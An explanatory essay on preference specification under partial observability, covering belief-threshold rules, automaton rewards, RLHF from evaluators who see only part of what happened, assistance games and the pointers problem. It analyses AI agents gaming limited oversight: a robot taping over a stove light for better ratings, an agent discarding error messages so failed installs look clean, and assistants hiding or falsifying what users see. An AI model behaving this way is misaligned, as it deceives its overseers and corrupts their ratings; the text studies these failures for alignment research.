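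The preference can then be a rule: if the probability that the burner is on exceeds Θ, turn the knob; otherwise leave. *Belief-State Query Policies for Planning With Preferences Under Partial Observability* (Bramblett and Srivastava, 2024) calls this comparison of a probability with a threshold a *belief-state query*. Designers can join queries with "and" or "or" to form conditions, attach an action to each condition, and arrange them as if-then-else rules so that exactly one rule applies to any belief.

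In the running example, a robot has lost contact with its spaceship and doesn't know which of the two is faulty. The user would rather risk an unnecessary repair to the robot than to the ship. The robot should therefore repair itself if it is probably broken, and otherwise repair the ship if the ship is probably broken. The user doesn't define "probably", so the solver chooses the thresholds. The objective still depends on the true state, because each step adds a penalty of 1 until the robot reaches the repair station for whichever is actually broken.

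Bramblett and Srivastava use beliefs to choose actions but not to measure success, because rewards based on beliefs can lead to wireheading. The stove rule blocks the tape, but mainly because its only actions are turning the knob and leaving. Adding "if unsure, do whatever makes you surer" would allow the tape again.

Their main theoretical result is that the expected cost is *piecewise constant* in the thresholds, meaning it stays flat over ranges of values and jumps between them. On an ordinary day, the stove robot can reach only two beliefs after looking, so only three ranges of Θ matter.

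| Threshold Θ | What the robot does | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.027 | Turns the knob whatever the light shows | 0.95 |
| From 0.027 to just below 0.692 | Turns the knob only if the light is lit | 0.967 |
| 0.692 or more | Always leaves the knob alone | 0.80 |

A solver can try one value from each range instead of infinitely many. Longer tasks have more reachable beliefs, but the number is finite for any fixed length. The number of different behaviours can still grow exponentially with the length. The cost also isn't convex, so a method that only takes steps that lower it can get stuck at a local minimum. In one version of the spaceship problem, the cost has two separate local minima.

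Bramblett and Srivastava propose a solver that starts with all possible thresholds as one region. It picks a point in a region, simulates a run, works out exactly which thresholds could have produced that run, and splits the region along the boundaries of that set. They prove that the solver finds the best region given unlimited samples. Restricting the search to thresholds is attractive because planning in a POMDP is hard in general. Finding an exact solution is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is fixed, which means it is thought to need exponential time, and no algorithm can do it in every case when the number of steps is unlimited (*Belief-State Engine*, 2026).

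In the published version of *Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs*, Bramblett and Srivastava describe tests on four problems: the spaceship, a car changing lanes before a merger, a rover collecting rock samples, and a robot that must visit a bank and then a shop. On the spaceship problem, the thresholds found by the new search had an expected cost 15.7% lower than random thresholds in the same rules. On the other three, random thresholds had more than three times the expected cost of those found by the search, so choosing the probability that counts as "probably" is a large part of the specification.

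An unconstrained planner had a 20% lower cost than the rules on the spaceship problem and a 13.3% lower cost on the errand to the bank and shop. However, its behaviour was consistent with the user's rules in only 7.3% of the spaceship runs and none of the errand runs. On the rover problem, the planner reached the goal in only 0.5% of runs without the rules.

The solver sets the threshold for "probably" to whatever minimises the stated cost, which may not be what the user had in mind. On the spaceship, two standard optimisation methods found thresholds with a 7.7% higher cost than the solver's but an 18.3% higher rate of reaching the goal. Someone stranded on the ship might well prefer those thresholds.

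The family can avoid this by fixing Θ directly. If it sets a threshold of 0.01, one dark reading isn't enough for the robot to leave, but a second independent one lowers the chance to 0.003, so the robot may leave. A reward function could produce the same caution only by misstating the value of the knob or the burner, since the threshold is the ratio of those values.

### Stages of a task

Some preferences concern the order of events, such as "check the stove after the last person has cooked and before anyone locks the door". A reward on the present state can't express them unless the state includes a record of the past. A *deterministic finite automaton* keeps this record as its current stage, with a rule for which stage follows each event. For the stove, the stages could be "not done", "burner off, family at home", "family out, burner off" and "family out, burner on". The third counts as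 success and the fourth as failure. If someone starts cooking again during the second stage, the automaton returns to the first.

Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use an automaton in place of the human evaluator. It tracks how many subgoals a trajectory completes in the right order, and the trajectory's score is

score = w_s × (subgoals completed) − w_d × (distance to the next one)

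with the first weight much larger than the second. The learning algorithm uses the scores only to decide which of two trajectories is better, then fits a reward model to those comparisons. The designer has to get the ranking right but doesn't have to calibrate the numbers.

They tried this on six tasks that restrict the order of the subgoals, such as mining materials for a sword or scanning and delivering stock in a warehouse. One version of the system learns the reward once, and the other keeps revising it as the agent improves. The revising version was the most efficient in two of four grid worlds and competitive in the other two, and both versions beat every alternative on the two larger tasks. One alternative was a hand-written reward, but they tested only one set of values (3 for a subgoal in order, −1 for one out of order, and so on), and a better-tuned set might have done as well.

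In all six tasks the agent could see the full state. The automaton has to know that the burner is off before it can move to the next stage, and the stove robot sees only the light. Alinejad and colleagues therefore propose keeping a confidence for each stage. If the light is dark and the family leaves, the robot would be 0.973 confident of the success stage and 0.027 confident of the failure stage. They also propose a score that takes beliefs into account:

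score = w_c N + w_b P + w_i I

N is the number of subgoals the agent has directly confirmed, P is the sum of all increases in its confidence about the unconfirmed ones, and I is the total decrease in the entropy of its belief. N normally has the largest weight and I the smallest. The original definition of P uses confidence about a subgoal's location, but for the stove the natural counterpart is confidence that the burner is off. A dark reading would then leave N at 0, add 0.173 to P and add 0.376 to I.

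Alinejad and colleagues haven't tested this extension, and the formula has a loophole. P counts rises in confidence but ignores falls. A robot that switches a cold burner on and then off sends its confidence from 1 to 0 and back, which adds 1 to P, and it can repeat this indefinitely. The entropy term doesn't have this problem because its rises and falls cancel. They also sketch a proof that the method is close to optimal, but the proof assumes accurate belief tracking.

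### Weighted features

A more familiar form lists the things that matter and gives each a weight:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

For the stove, the features φ might be whether the burner is off at departure (weight 1), the number of times the robot turns the knob (−0.05) and the minutes of delay (−0.01). When the robot can't observe a feature, it uses the expected value under its belief. If walking to the stove takes two minutes, walking there and turning the knob once lowers the weighted sum by 0.07, so the threshold for acting rises from 0.05 to 0.07.

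The weights make trade-offs explicit. Here, five minutes of delay are as bad as one turn of the knob, and a householder who disagrees can change one number. If she doesn't know her weights, an algorithm can learn them from her comparisons.

A weighted sum of features gives zero weight to anything missing from the list, and it treats each feature separately. A hot burner is dangerous in an empty house but normal while someone is making soup. Unless the designer adds a feature for "burner on with nobody home", the robot will keep switching off the burner while people are cooking.

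### A sentence

A language model can take the family's own wording, "leave with the stove off", as it stands. The sentence doesn't define when a stove is off, set a threshold or specify a penalty for delay, so the model has to supply all of these. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues argue in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* that an agent has to account for both users' stated objectives and the requirements they never state. For example, cutting the power to the whole house would turn off an electric stove, but it would also thaw the freezer. Neither the family's sentence nor the reward function defined over the burner and knob mentions the freezer, but a reader who knows about kitchens may think of it.

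A sentence, however, has no Θ to inspect. Two models could read the same instruction and act at different levels of doubt, and so could one model on different days. Writing "turn the knob unless you're at least 95% sure it's off" helps only if the model has a probability to compare with 95%. A language model doesn't keep an explicit belief as a POMDP planner does, and *Belief-State Engine* proposes adding one.

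Most of the other forms also begin as a sentence. The spaceship rules, for example, started as ordinary English, and a language model can help turn such a sentence into a goal or code.

### What favours each form

Rules suit the stove best, since there is one decision and the family can say how much doubt it will accept. An automaton is worth the extra work when order matters, and weighted features are worth it when several concerns must be traded off. A target distribution makes sense mainly if the family wants a spread of outcomes, or if the designer is already using active inference to make the robot explore. Text is the only one of the five that can cover things nobody thought to list. A designer can also combine these forms, for example by using a sentence for the general aim and a fixed threshold for the burner.

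| Form | Who can read it | What it leaves to inference | What a wrong belief does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | Someone at ease with probability; the effect of 0.73 is easy to miss | The route, unless the designer shapes the goal | Gives a false match, while honest uncertainty can earn credit |
| Threshold rules | The family | Θ, if the family leaves it open | Triggers the wrong rule, which a log of beliefs would reveal |
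| Automaton | The family, with the chart in front of it | When a stage counts as complete | Advances the task too early, and later stages inherit the mistake |
| Weighted features | The family can read the list, but judging the weights takes practice | Anything missing from the list | Shifts the score in proportion to the error |
| Plain text | Anyone | Nearly everything | Hard to trace if the model keeps no explicit belief |

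None of these forms corrects the robot's belief. If the bulb has burnt out and the robot's model doesn't allow for that, the light is always dark, so the robot always computes a 0.027 probability that the burner is hot. In a fifth of cases, it leaves a hot burner behind. Lowering Θ to 0.01 doesn't help, because the robot just checks the same dead bulb a second time.

With rules or an automaton, though, the designer can require an action instead of a belief, such as turning the knob before every departure regardless of the light. This earns 0.95 whether or not the bulb works, while relying on the light earns 0.967 if the bulb works and 0.80 if it doesn't. Ignoring the light is therefore better once the chance of a dead bulb exceeds about one in ten.

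## Learning from people who see only part of what happened

A family that can't write down what it wants can rate the robot's work instead, and RLHF will build the specification from the ratings. Suppose the householder rates from her office, where all she gets is a live view of the stove's light. She starts with the same probabilities as the robot, but she doesn't know that it can turn the knob or that it has tape. A dark light makes her 0.973 confident that the burner is off, and a lit one leaves her at 0.308. Averaging over what she might see, and subtracting the usual penalties for the knob and the tape, gives these scores:

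| Action | Score from her ratings | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Turn the knob | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Tape over the light | 0.96 | 0.79 |

She answers honestly and reasons correctly from what she knows, but the worst action gets the best score. The knob loses points because a working light still gives false alarms, and she can't tell they are false.

### What the reward model learns

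Lang and colleagues put the evaluator's beliefs into a matrix B, with a row for each sequence of observations she might see and a column for each sequence of states that might have occurred. Each entry is the probability she gives to that state sequence after seeing those observations. For the stove, with columns for off and on, the dark row is (0.973, 0.027) and the lit row is (0.308, 0.692). Multiplying B by the true returns G (1 for off and 0 for on) gives the return she expects after each observation sequence. Her beliefs don't have to be accurate, or even follow Bayes' rule.

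She then chooses between two recordings by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these expected returns in place of the true ones.

A standard RLHF system assumes that she compared the true returns. It inverts the logistic function and takes the result as a difference in true return. What it recovers, up to a constant, is the *observation return*

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

where O(s) is the sequence of observations that the trajectory s produces. More comparisons make the estimate of G_obs more precise but bring it no closer to G. The agent is then trained to maximise J_obs, the average of G_obs over the trajectories its policy produces, when people wanted it to maximise J, the average of G.

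The derivation requires deterministic observations. If they are random, the system learns from choice probabilities averaged over everything she might have seen, and the average of a logistic function's values is generally not its value at the average input. The stove's light is random as described, but including whether the light is wrong that day in the state makes it deterministic without changing the numbers above. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the agent on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, has the same problem.

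J_obs equals J in one exceptional case, when the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly. A householder who knew that the robot always tapes the light would ignore the light and score the tape at 0.79. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic and point out that such an evaluator could give correct feedback without watching anything.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

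A trajectory can look better or worse than it is. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Two definitions compare a policy's errors, averaged over its trajectories, with those of a reference policy, usually the one with the highest true value J. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower than the reference's.

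The second definition can seem odd, since lowering the underestimation error means informing the evaluator better. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time planning, or she could spend the whole hour on last week. The adviser would learn more from the longer account, but it would be a worse use of the hour.

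Their main theorem assumes deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons. Under these assumptions, a policy that maximises J_obs but isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly best policy that doesn't maximise J_obs.

The proof uses the fact that at most one of the two errors is above zero for any trajectory, so E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. Averaging over trajectories gives J_obs − J on the right-hand side. The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for the selected policy. Its average overestimation error must therefore be higher, or its average underestimation error lower. Given the higher J_obs and lower J, either of these satisfies one of the definitions.

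Compared with turning the knob, taping the light raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 0.195, because one time in five the burner is hot while the light makes it seem cold. It also lowers the average underestimation error from 0.094 to 0.022, because it removes most of her unwarranted doubt when the burner is cold.

The theorem follows from an identity, so it classifies the errors but doesn't predict how often they happen. It also doesn't require the agent to intend anything. Finding that a policy's ratings are too high isn't enough to show that the policy is bad. Lang and colleagues construct cases where the selected policy is the best one available but still looks better than it is, and others where it is a poor choice but looks worse than it is.

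One objection is that real people don't choose by the Bradley-Terry formula and might choose in a way that avoids the problem. Lang and colleagues answer with an example in which no pattern of choices gets the agent to take the third of three actions. That action usually leads to the best outcome but occasionally leads to the first action's outcome. The evaluator can't distinguish the best outcome from the second action's outcome. If her choices favour the appearance these two outcomes share, the agent takes the second action, which always produces it. If they favour the first action's outcome, the agent takes the first action.

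### An error message that nobody sees

Lang and colleagues analyze two cases in which an agent installs software on a user's computer and the evaluator reads only the log file. In the first, the agent installs drivers for a graphics chip and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on it. The agent can also add `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

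Installing the drivers has a reward of 1, a successful CUDA installation 10 and a failed one −5. Hiding the failure subtracts a further penalty r. The installation succeeds with probability p. If the log shows the drivers and nothing else, the evaluator gives probability p_H to a hidden failure and 1 − p_H to the agent having stopped there. With p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, the returns are:

| After installing the drivers | True return | Observation return |
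|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and discard any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore selects the policy that discards errors, which is deceptive inflation. The two installation policies differ only when the installation fails. A logged failure has a return of −4 in total, while the silent log is worth 1 − p_H(5 + r) to the evaluator. Hiding therefore pays whenever

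p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

For r = 1 the threshold is 0.83, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure will still train the agent to conceal failures. This happens because she deducts the full amount for a failure she can see but only a share of it for one she suspects. If she minded concealment much more, with r = 20, being just over 20% sure would be enough to deter it.

If the evaluator is suspicious enough, the problem is solved as long as the installation is worth attempting, which it is when p is above 1/3. Below that, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. With p = 0.1, r = 1 and p_H = 0.9, stopping has a true return of 1, but the evaluator estimates it at −4.4 because she suspects a hidden failure. Attempting the installation with errors logged has a true return of −2.5, which she estimates correctly, so RLHF selects the attempt. This is overjustification,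 because the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding a failed one.

No level of suspicion makes RLHF select stopping when p is between 0 and 1/3. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while discarding errors produces that log after a failure and a visible success otherwise, so discarding errors always looks better than stopping.

### A success message that nobody wants

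In the second case, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default setting logs only failures. A "verbose" setting also logs successes, but it produces a longer log than the evaluator wants to read. Trying to install NumPy earns a reward of 5 if it succeeds with the default setting, 5 − r if it succeeds with the verbose setting and −1 if it fails. If the log shows only Python, either NumPy was installed with the default setting, to which the evaluator assigns probability p_D, or the agent never tried to install it.

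With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the returns after Python are as follows.

| Action | True return | Observation return, p_D = 0.9 | Observation return, p_D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install with default logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting evaluator ends up with an agent that does nothing and gets credit anyway, while a suspicious one ends up with an agent that fills the log with proof of its work. The switch between these outcomes happens at p_D = [p(6 − r) − 1]/5, which is 0.3 here. Both evaluators want the default installation, but neither gets it, because doing nothing always produces the favorable log, while the default installation produces it only when it succeeds.

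Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by fitting rewards to a simulated evaluator's choice probabilities and computing the best policy for those rewards. In the CUDA case, the policy changed exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy case, it differed from the prediction in four settings, where the agent installed verbosely instead of stopping. One possible reason is that the formula is for a learning system that can assign any return to any trajectory, while the system in the experiment had to build returns from a reward for each state.

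### What stays unknown when the evaluator's beliefs are known

So far the learning system has wrongly modeled the evaluator as seeing everything. Suppose instead that it has her matrix B and includes it in the model it fits to her choices.

For the stove this works. If the system knows that she values a dark light at 0.973 and a lit one at 0.308, it has two equations in two unknowns:

0.973 x + 0.027 y = 0.973

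0.308 x + 0.692 y = 0.308

The solution is x = 1 for a burner that is off and y = 0 for one that is on. Noise alone therefore doesn't stop a system from learning the return. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for observations that are only noisy, provided the evaluator reasons correctly and rules nothing out in advance. The system doesn't need to know which observations she received.

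The difficulty comes from trajectories that look exactly alike. Her choices depend on the true returns only through B·G, so adding any G′ with B·G′ = 0 leaves all her choices unchanged. Mathematicians call the set of all such G′ the *kernel* of B, written ker B. Some of these changes are impossible, though, because a return has to be a sum of rewards for states. Let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward function into returns by adding up the discounted rewards along each trajectory. Its *image*, im Γ, contains every set of returns that some reward function could produce. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ fits all of the evaluator's choices exactly when

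G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

for some constant c. They call ker B ∩ im Γ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, her choices determine the return up to a constant, as they do when she sees everything.

The CUDA case has a dangerous ambiguity. After a successful installation, the log looks the same whether or not the agent chose to discard error messages, because there were none. Suppose the evaluator considers the two possibilities equally likely. A reward function that adds 100 to a success with errors discarded and subtracts 100 from an ordinary success leaves the average at 10, so it fits her choices as well as the true reward function does. An agent trained on it will always discard errors. More comparisons can't distinguish the two functions, because no other trajectory contains either kind of success.

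In the NumPy case, two trajectories also look alike: a quiet success and stopping after Python. Here, however, other trajectories settle the matter. If the agent tries NumPy first, without Python, the attempt fails and the log shows it. Writing out the rewards state by state gives

G(Python, stop) = G(Python, failed NumPy) − G(failed NumPy only) + G(nothing)

The evaluator can identify all three trajectories on the right from their logs, so the system can work out the return for stopping. An evaluator with p_D = 0.9 values the quiet log at 4.5 more than that return, and dividing 4.5 by 0.9 gives 5, the true reward for NumPy.

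Lang and colleagues tried both kinds of learning system on a simulated evaluator, with r = 1 throughout.

| Case | Truly best | Standard RLHF | RLHF that knows B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 | Install and log errors | Install and discard errors | Install and discard errors |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 | Stop | Install and log errors | Stop |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_D = 0.9 | Default logging | Stop | Default logging |
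| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_D = 0.1 | Default logging | Verbose logging | Default logging |

Knowing B led to the best policy in three of the four cases, but the theory guarantees only the two NumPy results. Both CUDA cases have the ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck. They also give an example where some return functions that fit the evaluator's choices lead to worse policies than standard RLHF. Even a designer who models the evaluator perfectly therefore needs a rule for choosing among the functions that fit, such as acting cautiously when they conflict.

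Sometimes timing supplies the missing information. In another of their examples, two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time before the next informative observation. The delays are enough to determine each state's reward.

### When the model of the evaluator is slightly wrong

Nobody will know B exactly, so Lang and colleagues also prove a robustness result. Suppose there is no ambiguity and the assumed matrix differs from the true one by at most a small amount ρ. The learned return function G̃ then satisfies

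‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

where Q depends on B and on which returns are possible. A small error in B therefore causes a small error in the return, and they derive a limit on the loss from following the resulting policy. However, Q becomes large when B comes close to giving two different return functions the same ratings.

In the NumPy case, an error of 0.1 in the assumed p_D can be harmless or can change the agent's decision. If the evaluator's true p_D is 0.9 and the system assumes 0.8, it divides 4.5 by 0.8 and values NumPy at 5.6 instead of 5, which doesn't affect the decision. If her true p_D is 0.1 and the system assumes 0.2, it divides 0.5 by 0.2 and values a quiet installation at 2.5. The default installation then appears to return 0.75 and the verbose one 1.5, so the agent goes back to filling the log.

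Estimating B for real people would be hard because it differs from person to person and depends on what each of them expects the agent to do, as the householder's ignorance of the tape showed. Lang and colleagues add that people don't hold beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, and suggest modelling what people expect of the features that matter to them. They also propose collecting some costly ratings from people who see everything, or letting the evaluator question the agent. Questioning works only if the agent answers truthfully and the evaluator can understand the answers.

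The thresholds for suspicion and trust come only from these experiments with simulated evaluators, where the evaluators are formulas and the environments have about seven states. For evidence from language models, Lang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, which found that deceptive behaviour emerged from training with evaluators who saw only part of what happened or had little time. A lack of time fits the same framework, since a page of the log that the evaluator never gets to is in effect hidden.

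### When the learner has to infer the state

In all of this, the agent sees the whole state. The stove robot doesn't, so it has to infer what happened in the two recordings before it can learn from a comparison. Zolnouri and Cayci analyse this second problem and set the first aside by assuming that the evaluator's choices follow the beliefs a correct model would give.

Their learning system estimates a transition model and an observation model from recorded actions and observations, then uses both models to compute beliefs along each recorded trajectory. The reward is a weighted sum of features. The system computes each feature's expected value under those beliefs and fits the weights to the evaluator's choices.

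To limit the error in the beliefs, Zolnouri and Cayci use two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, κ_P, measures how far two different states overlap in what they lead to next under the same action, taking the pair with the least overlap. The second, κ_Φ, measures the overlap in the observations that two states produce. Their mixing condition is

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

If it holds, the expected error in the belief after t steps is at most

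c × (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α)

where c is the error that one update can add, which is proportional to the errors in the estimated models. The second factor never exceeds 1/(1 − α), however long the robot runs.

A light that is right nine times in ten has κ_Φ = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so α = 3.4 × (1 − κ_P). If a burner changes only when someone turns it, κ_P = 0 and α = 3.4, which is far from meeting the condition. In a busy kitchen where people keep adjusting the stove, a burner might be on at the next step with probability 0.3 if it is on now and 0.1 if it is off. The overlap κ_P is then 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, so α = 0.68 and the belief error stays below about 3.1 times c.

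A better light makes the condition harder to meet, because Bayes' rule can magnify a small difference between two beliefs and the proof has to allow for that at every step. With a useless light (κ_Φ = 1), any overlap between futures is enough, while a nearly perfect light requires κ_P above about 0.75. In practice, though, a robot with an excellent light would usually correct its mistakes quickly.

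The step from beliefs to features is simpler because the expected features change at most in proportion to changes in the belief. The average belief error over a trajectory therefore limits the error in the trajectory's total features. A comparison depends on a whole recording, not on a single moment, so Zolnouri and Cayci prove that this average stays small with high probability.

The final bound on the reward weights combines the errors from noisy choices, wrong beliefs and regularisation, which corrects for comparisons that are too alike to determine the weights. For instance, if every recording with a longer delay also shows the robot turning the knob, the comparisons don't show separately how much the family minds each. Regularisation then pulls the weights towards zero, which makes the answer stable but adds some bias.

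An engineer can replace the estimated model with a neural network that maps histories directly to beliefs, and the rest of the analysis still holds if the network's average error has a known upper bound.

However, the proofs require strong assumptions. The true environment must belong to the family of models being fitted, the starting distribution must be known, the reward must be linear in known features, and the method for estimating the model must start close to the right answer. Zolnouri and Cayci also run synthetic experiments on belief stability, model estimation and reward learning from perturbed beliefs. They leave training a policy on the learned reward to future work.

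The householder and her robot have both problems, and neither analysis covers the combination. A better model of the kitchen would let the robot fit her ratings more accurately, including the one that puts tape first.

### When a helpful assistant hides something

An *assistance game* is a formal model in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant has to learn this function from her behaviour, but it is judged by the true reward rather than by how good things look to her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether such an assistant would ever have a reason to restrict what the person sees, in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*.

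Often the assistant has the opposite incentive, to show the user more. In one example, the assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, with a 50% chance of success. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns a reward of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, her expected reward for running it is −0.5, so she doesn't. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success, and the expected reward rises to 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, unlike the RLHF agent in the earlier example, which discarded them.

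Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes with observations* if another action has the same effect on the world and the same reward but gives the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce the second by scrambling the first, but couldn't produce the first from the second. Covering the stove's light with tape would count as interference if using tape didn't lower the reward. Someone watching a working light could reproduce the taped light's readings by writing "dark" every time, but nobody could recover the working light's readings from the taped one.

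They prove that an assistant that knows nothing the person doesn't can always act optimally without such actions. If it knows something more, it may need them. In their example, the user asks for a list of the CUDA versions available to install, and only the assistant knows which of them are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list. The best policy is to remove every incompatible version so that whatever she picks will work, even though each removal, taken alone, deprives her of information.

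Emmons and colleagues resolve the apparent paradox by looking at the assistant's whole policy. A user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't have learned from the full list. They prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the level of the whole policy. Unlimited, effortless communication from the assistant to the person also removes the need for interfering actions. In practice, messages take time to read and people sometimes misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to interfere to matter even for assistants that can write to their users.

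Wanting to learn a user's preferences can also give the assistant an incentive to distort what she sees. For example, a user is choosing between two computers for a job, and she cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors. Both available machines have ordinary processors, so her choice would not reveal that preference. The assistant can make one of them appear to have graphics chips, see which she picks, and use the answer when it schedules later jobs for her. She could instead signal her preference through a code, such as picking the first machine if she likes graphics chips, but she and the assistant would need to have agreed on it. If the two can communicate in both directions, the assistant does not need to mislead her.

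The third incentive comes from people's mistakes. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page would tell her which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary would tell her only which is better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, the expected value of her choice is 3.93 after reading the summary and 3.86 after reading the manual. This small gain doesn't come from saving her reading effort. Under the formula, people are more likely to choose the worse setting when the two are close in value, and a user who has read only the summary can't tell when they are close. The example doesn't show whether real users behave this way, which is an empirical question.

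Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game with five products, each worth the sum of two numbers. The simulated person sees one number for every product, and the assistant sees the other number for some of them and can hide products from her. When the assistant saw no numbers, hiding any product lowered the average payoff. The more numbers the assistant saw, the more products it was worth hiding, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also wasted what the person knew about it. When she chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products, which made the choice for her.

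Emmons and colleagues avoid calling any of this deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Interference leaves her less certain but doesn't mislead her. The same is true if she is unsure of the policy but assigns accurate probabilities to the possible policies.

That defence depends on the user knowing that what she sees may be misleading, and Lang and colleagues' evaluator goes wrong because she doesn't know this. The user with the shortened list does well even if she takes it at face value. But the assistant deliberately gives a false belief to the user who picks a machine for graphics chips it doesn't have, unless she knows that the display may be false. It is hard to see why the assistant's good intentions would make this anything other than deception.

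The householder at her office can't tell from the feed alone why a robot has covered the stove's light. It might have done so because the bulb has burnt out and a dark reading would mislead her, or because a covered light gets better ratings. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants should disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. For the stove, that would mean a notice beside the picture saying that the robot has covered the light, and a button that makes it take the tape off.

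## Linking human concepts to the variables in a machine's model

A reward for having the burner off works only if the robot's model has a variable for the burner and the designer can find it. As Hibbard admitted, neither is certain in a learned model. A robot that learns from camera images will form whatever variables help it predict the next image, and those variables have no labels.

The robot's model might have no variable for whether the burner is on. If the light nearly always matched the burner during training, a variable for the light alone would predict the images almost as well. Or the model might have a variable that differs from the family's concept. Suppose it tracks whether current is flowing to the burner. This usually matches what the family means by "off", but a burner switched off a minute ago can still set fire to a tea towel. The family means something closer to "safe to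 leave", and a robot rewarded for stopping the current would leave a towel on the hot burner.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) calls the general version of this difficulty the main conceptual barrier to building AI that does what people want. He represents a person as an idealised Bayesian agent with a causal model of the world. This agent chooses the action with the highest E[u(X)], where u is its utility function, X is the set of variables in its model, and the expectation uses the model's probabilities.

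Most of the variables in X are latent. People infer trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches their eyes. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. The inputs to u are therefore mostly things that nobody observes.

People also care about the actual values of these variables, not their own estimates of them. E[u(X)] is only an estimate of u(X), and the person may never learn the true value. Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. You would mind if the engraver left your name off, even though you would never find out.

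A person may not even estimate a variable she cares about. If her utility is a sum of terms f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … and a decision affects only X₃, she can compare her options by computing just f(X₃). This is how someone can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about him. Her behaviour then doesn't reveal how much she values his happiness, however rational she is.

These variables belong to her model, and the machine has a different one. Hers may contain things that don't exist. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, and doesn't just want to believe that they are. The machine will make bad predictions if it adopts her model, but if it uses its own, u may have no inputs. The *pointers problem* is to say which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in hers, and what "correspond" means.

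Ignoring this problem can lead an AI to learn the wrong preferences. Suppose an AI asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. Mass graves would appear in the pictures mostly through news coverage, so the AI would learn that people prefer mass killings to stay out of the news. People could rank the AI's actions instead, but they would then have to predict each action's effects, and some actions might not fit their model of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted a premodern thinker's.

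Wentworth expects many human concepts to have counterparts in a machine's model. Trees, for example, form a repeating pattern, and examining one helps predict the others, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice them.

### Objections and variations

One objection is that the ghosts pose no problem, because if they don't exist, the person can stop worrying about them, and most of her values never depended on them. Abram Demski describes a harder case, in which a person's reasons for honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives all refer to the ghosts of her ancestors. She would form new values after learning that there are no ghosts, but she doesn't trust her first reaction to be right. An assistant that predicted this reaction and acted on it would ignore her wish to think the matter through.

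Demski also considers concepts, such as depression, that are useful but may not name a single thing. Many psychologists think depression is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other, with no one hidden cause. An AI might model the symptoms in detail and have no variable for depression. It shouldn't fall back on the cruder human model, and it certainly shouldn't aim to convince people that depression is cured. Demski suggests letting people judge which models track the things they care about. A patient can believe that a good psychiatrist assesses her depression better than she does, and she could come to believe the same of an AI. She has to believe that the AI's estimates follow the truth. If the AI instead aimed for agreement with her own estimates, it could achieve that by fooling her.

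Demski distinguishes this mismatch between models from several related problems. People can't evaluate a whole world, so someone has to define what would count as a better evaluation than theirs. People's choices also fit many utility functions. And an assistant whose goal refers to a person's values might change those values to make them easier to satisfy.

Another objection is that Wentworth conflates lacking a concept with not caring about what it describes. An alien could understand exactly what people mean by happiness and still not care about it. Wentworth replies that a shared concept only makes a pointer possible. Someone still has to specify the concept precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones, and then get the machine to act on that specification, which is a separate task.

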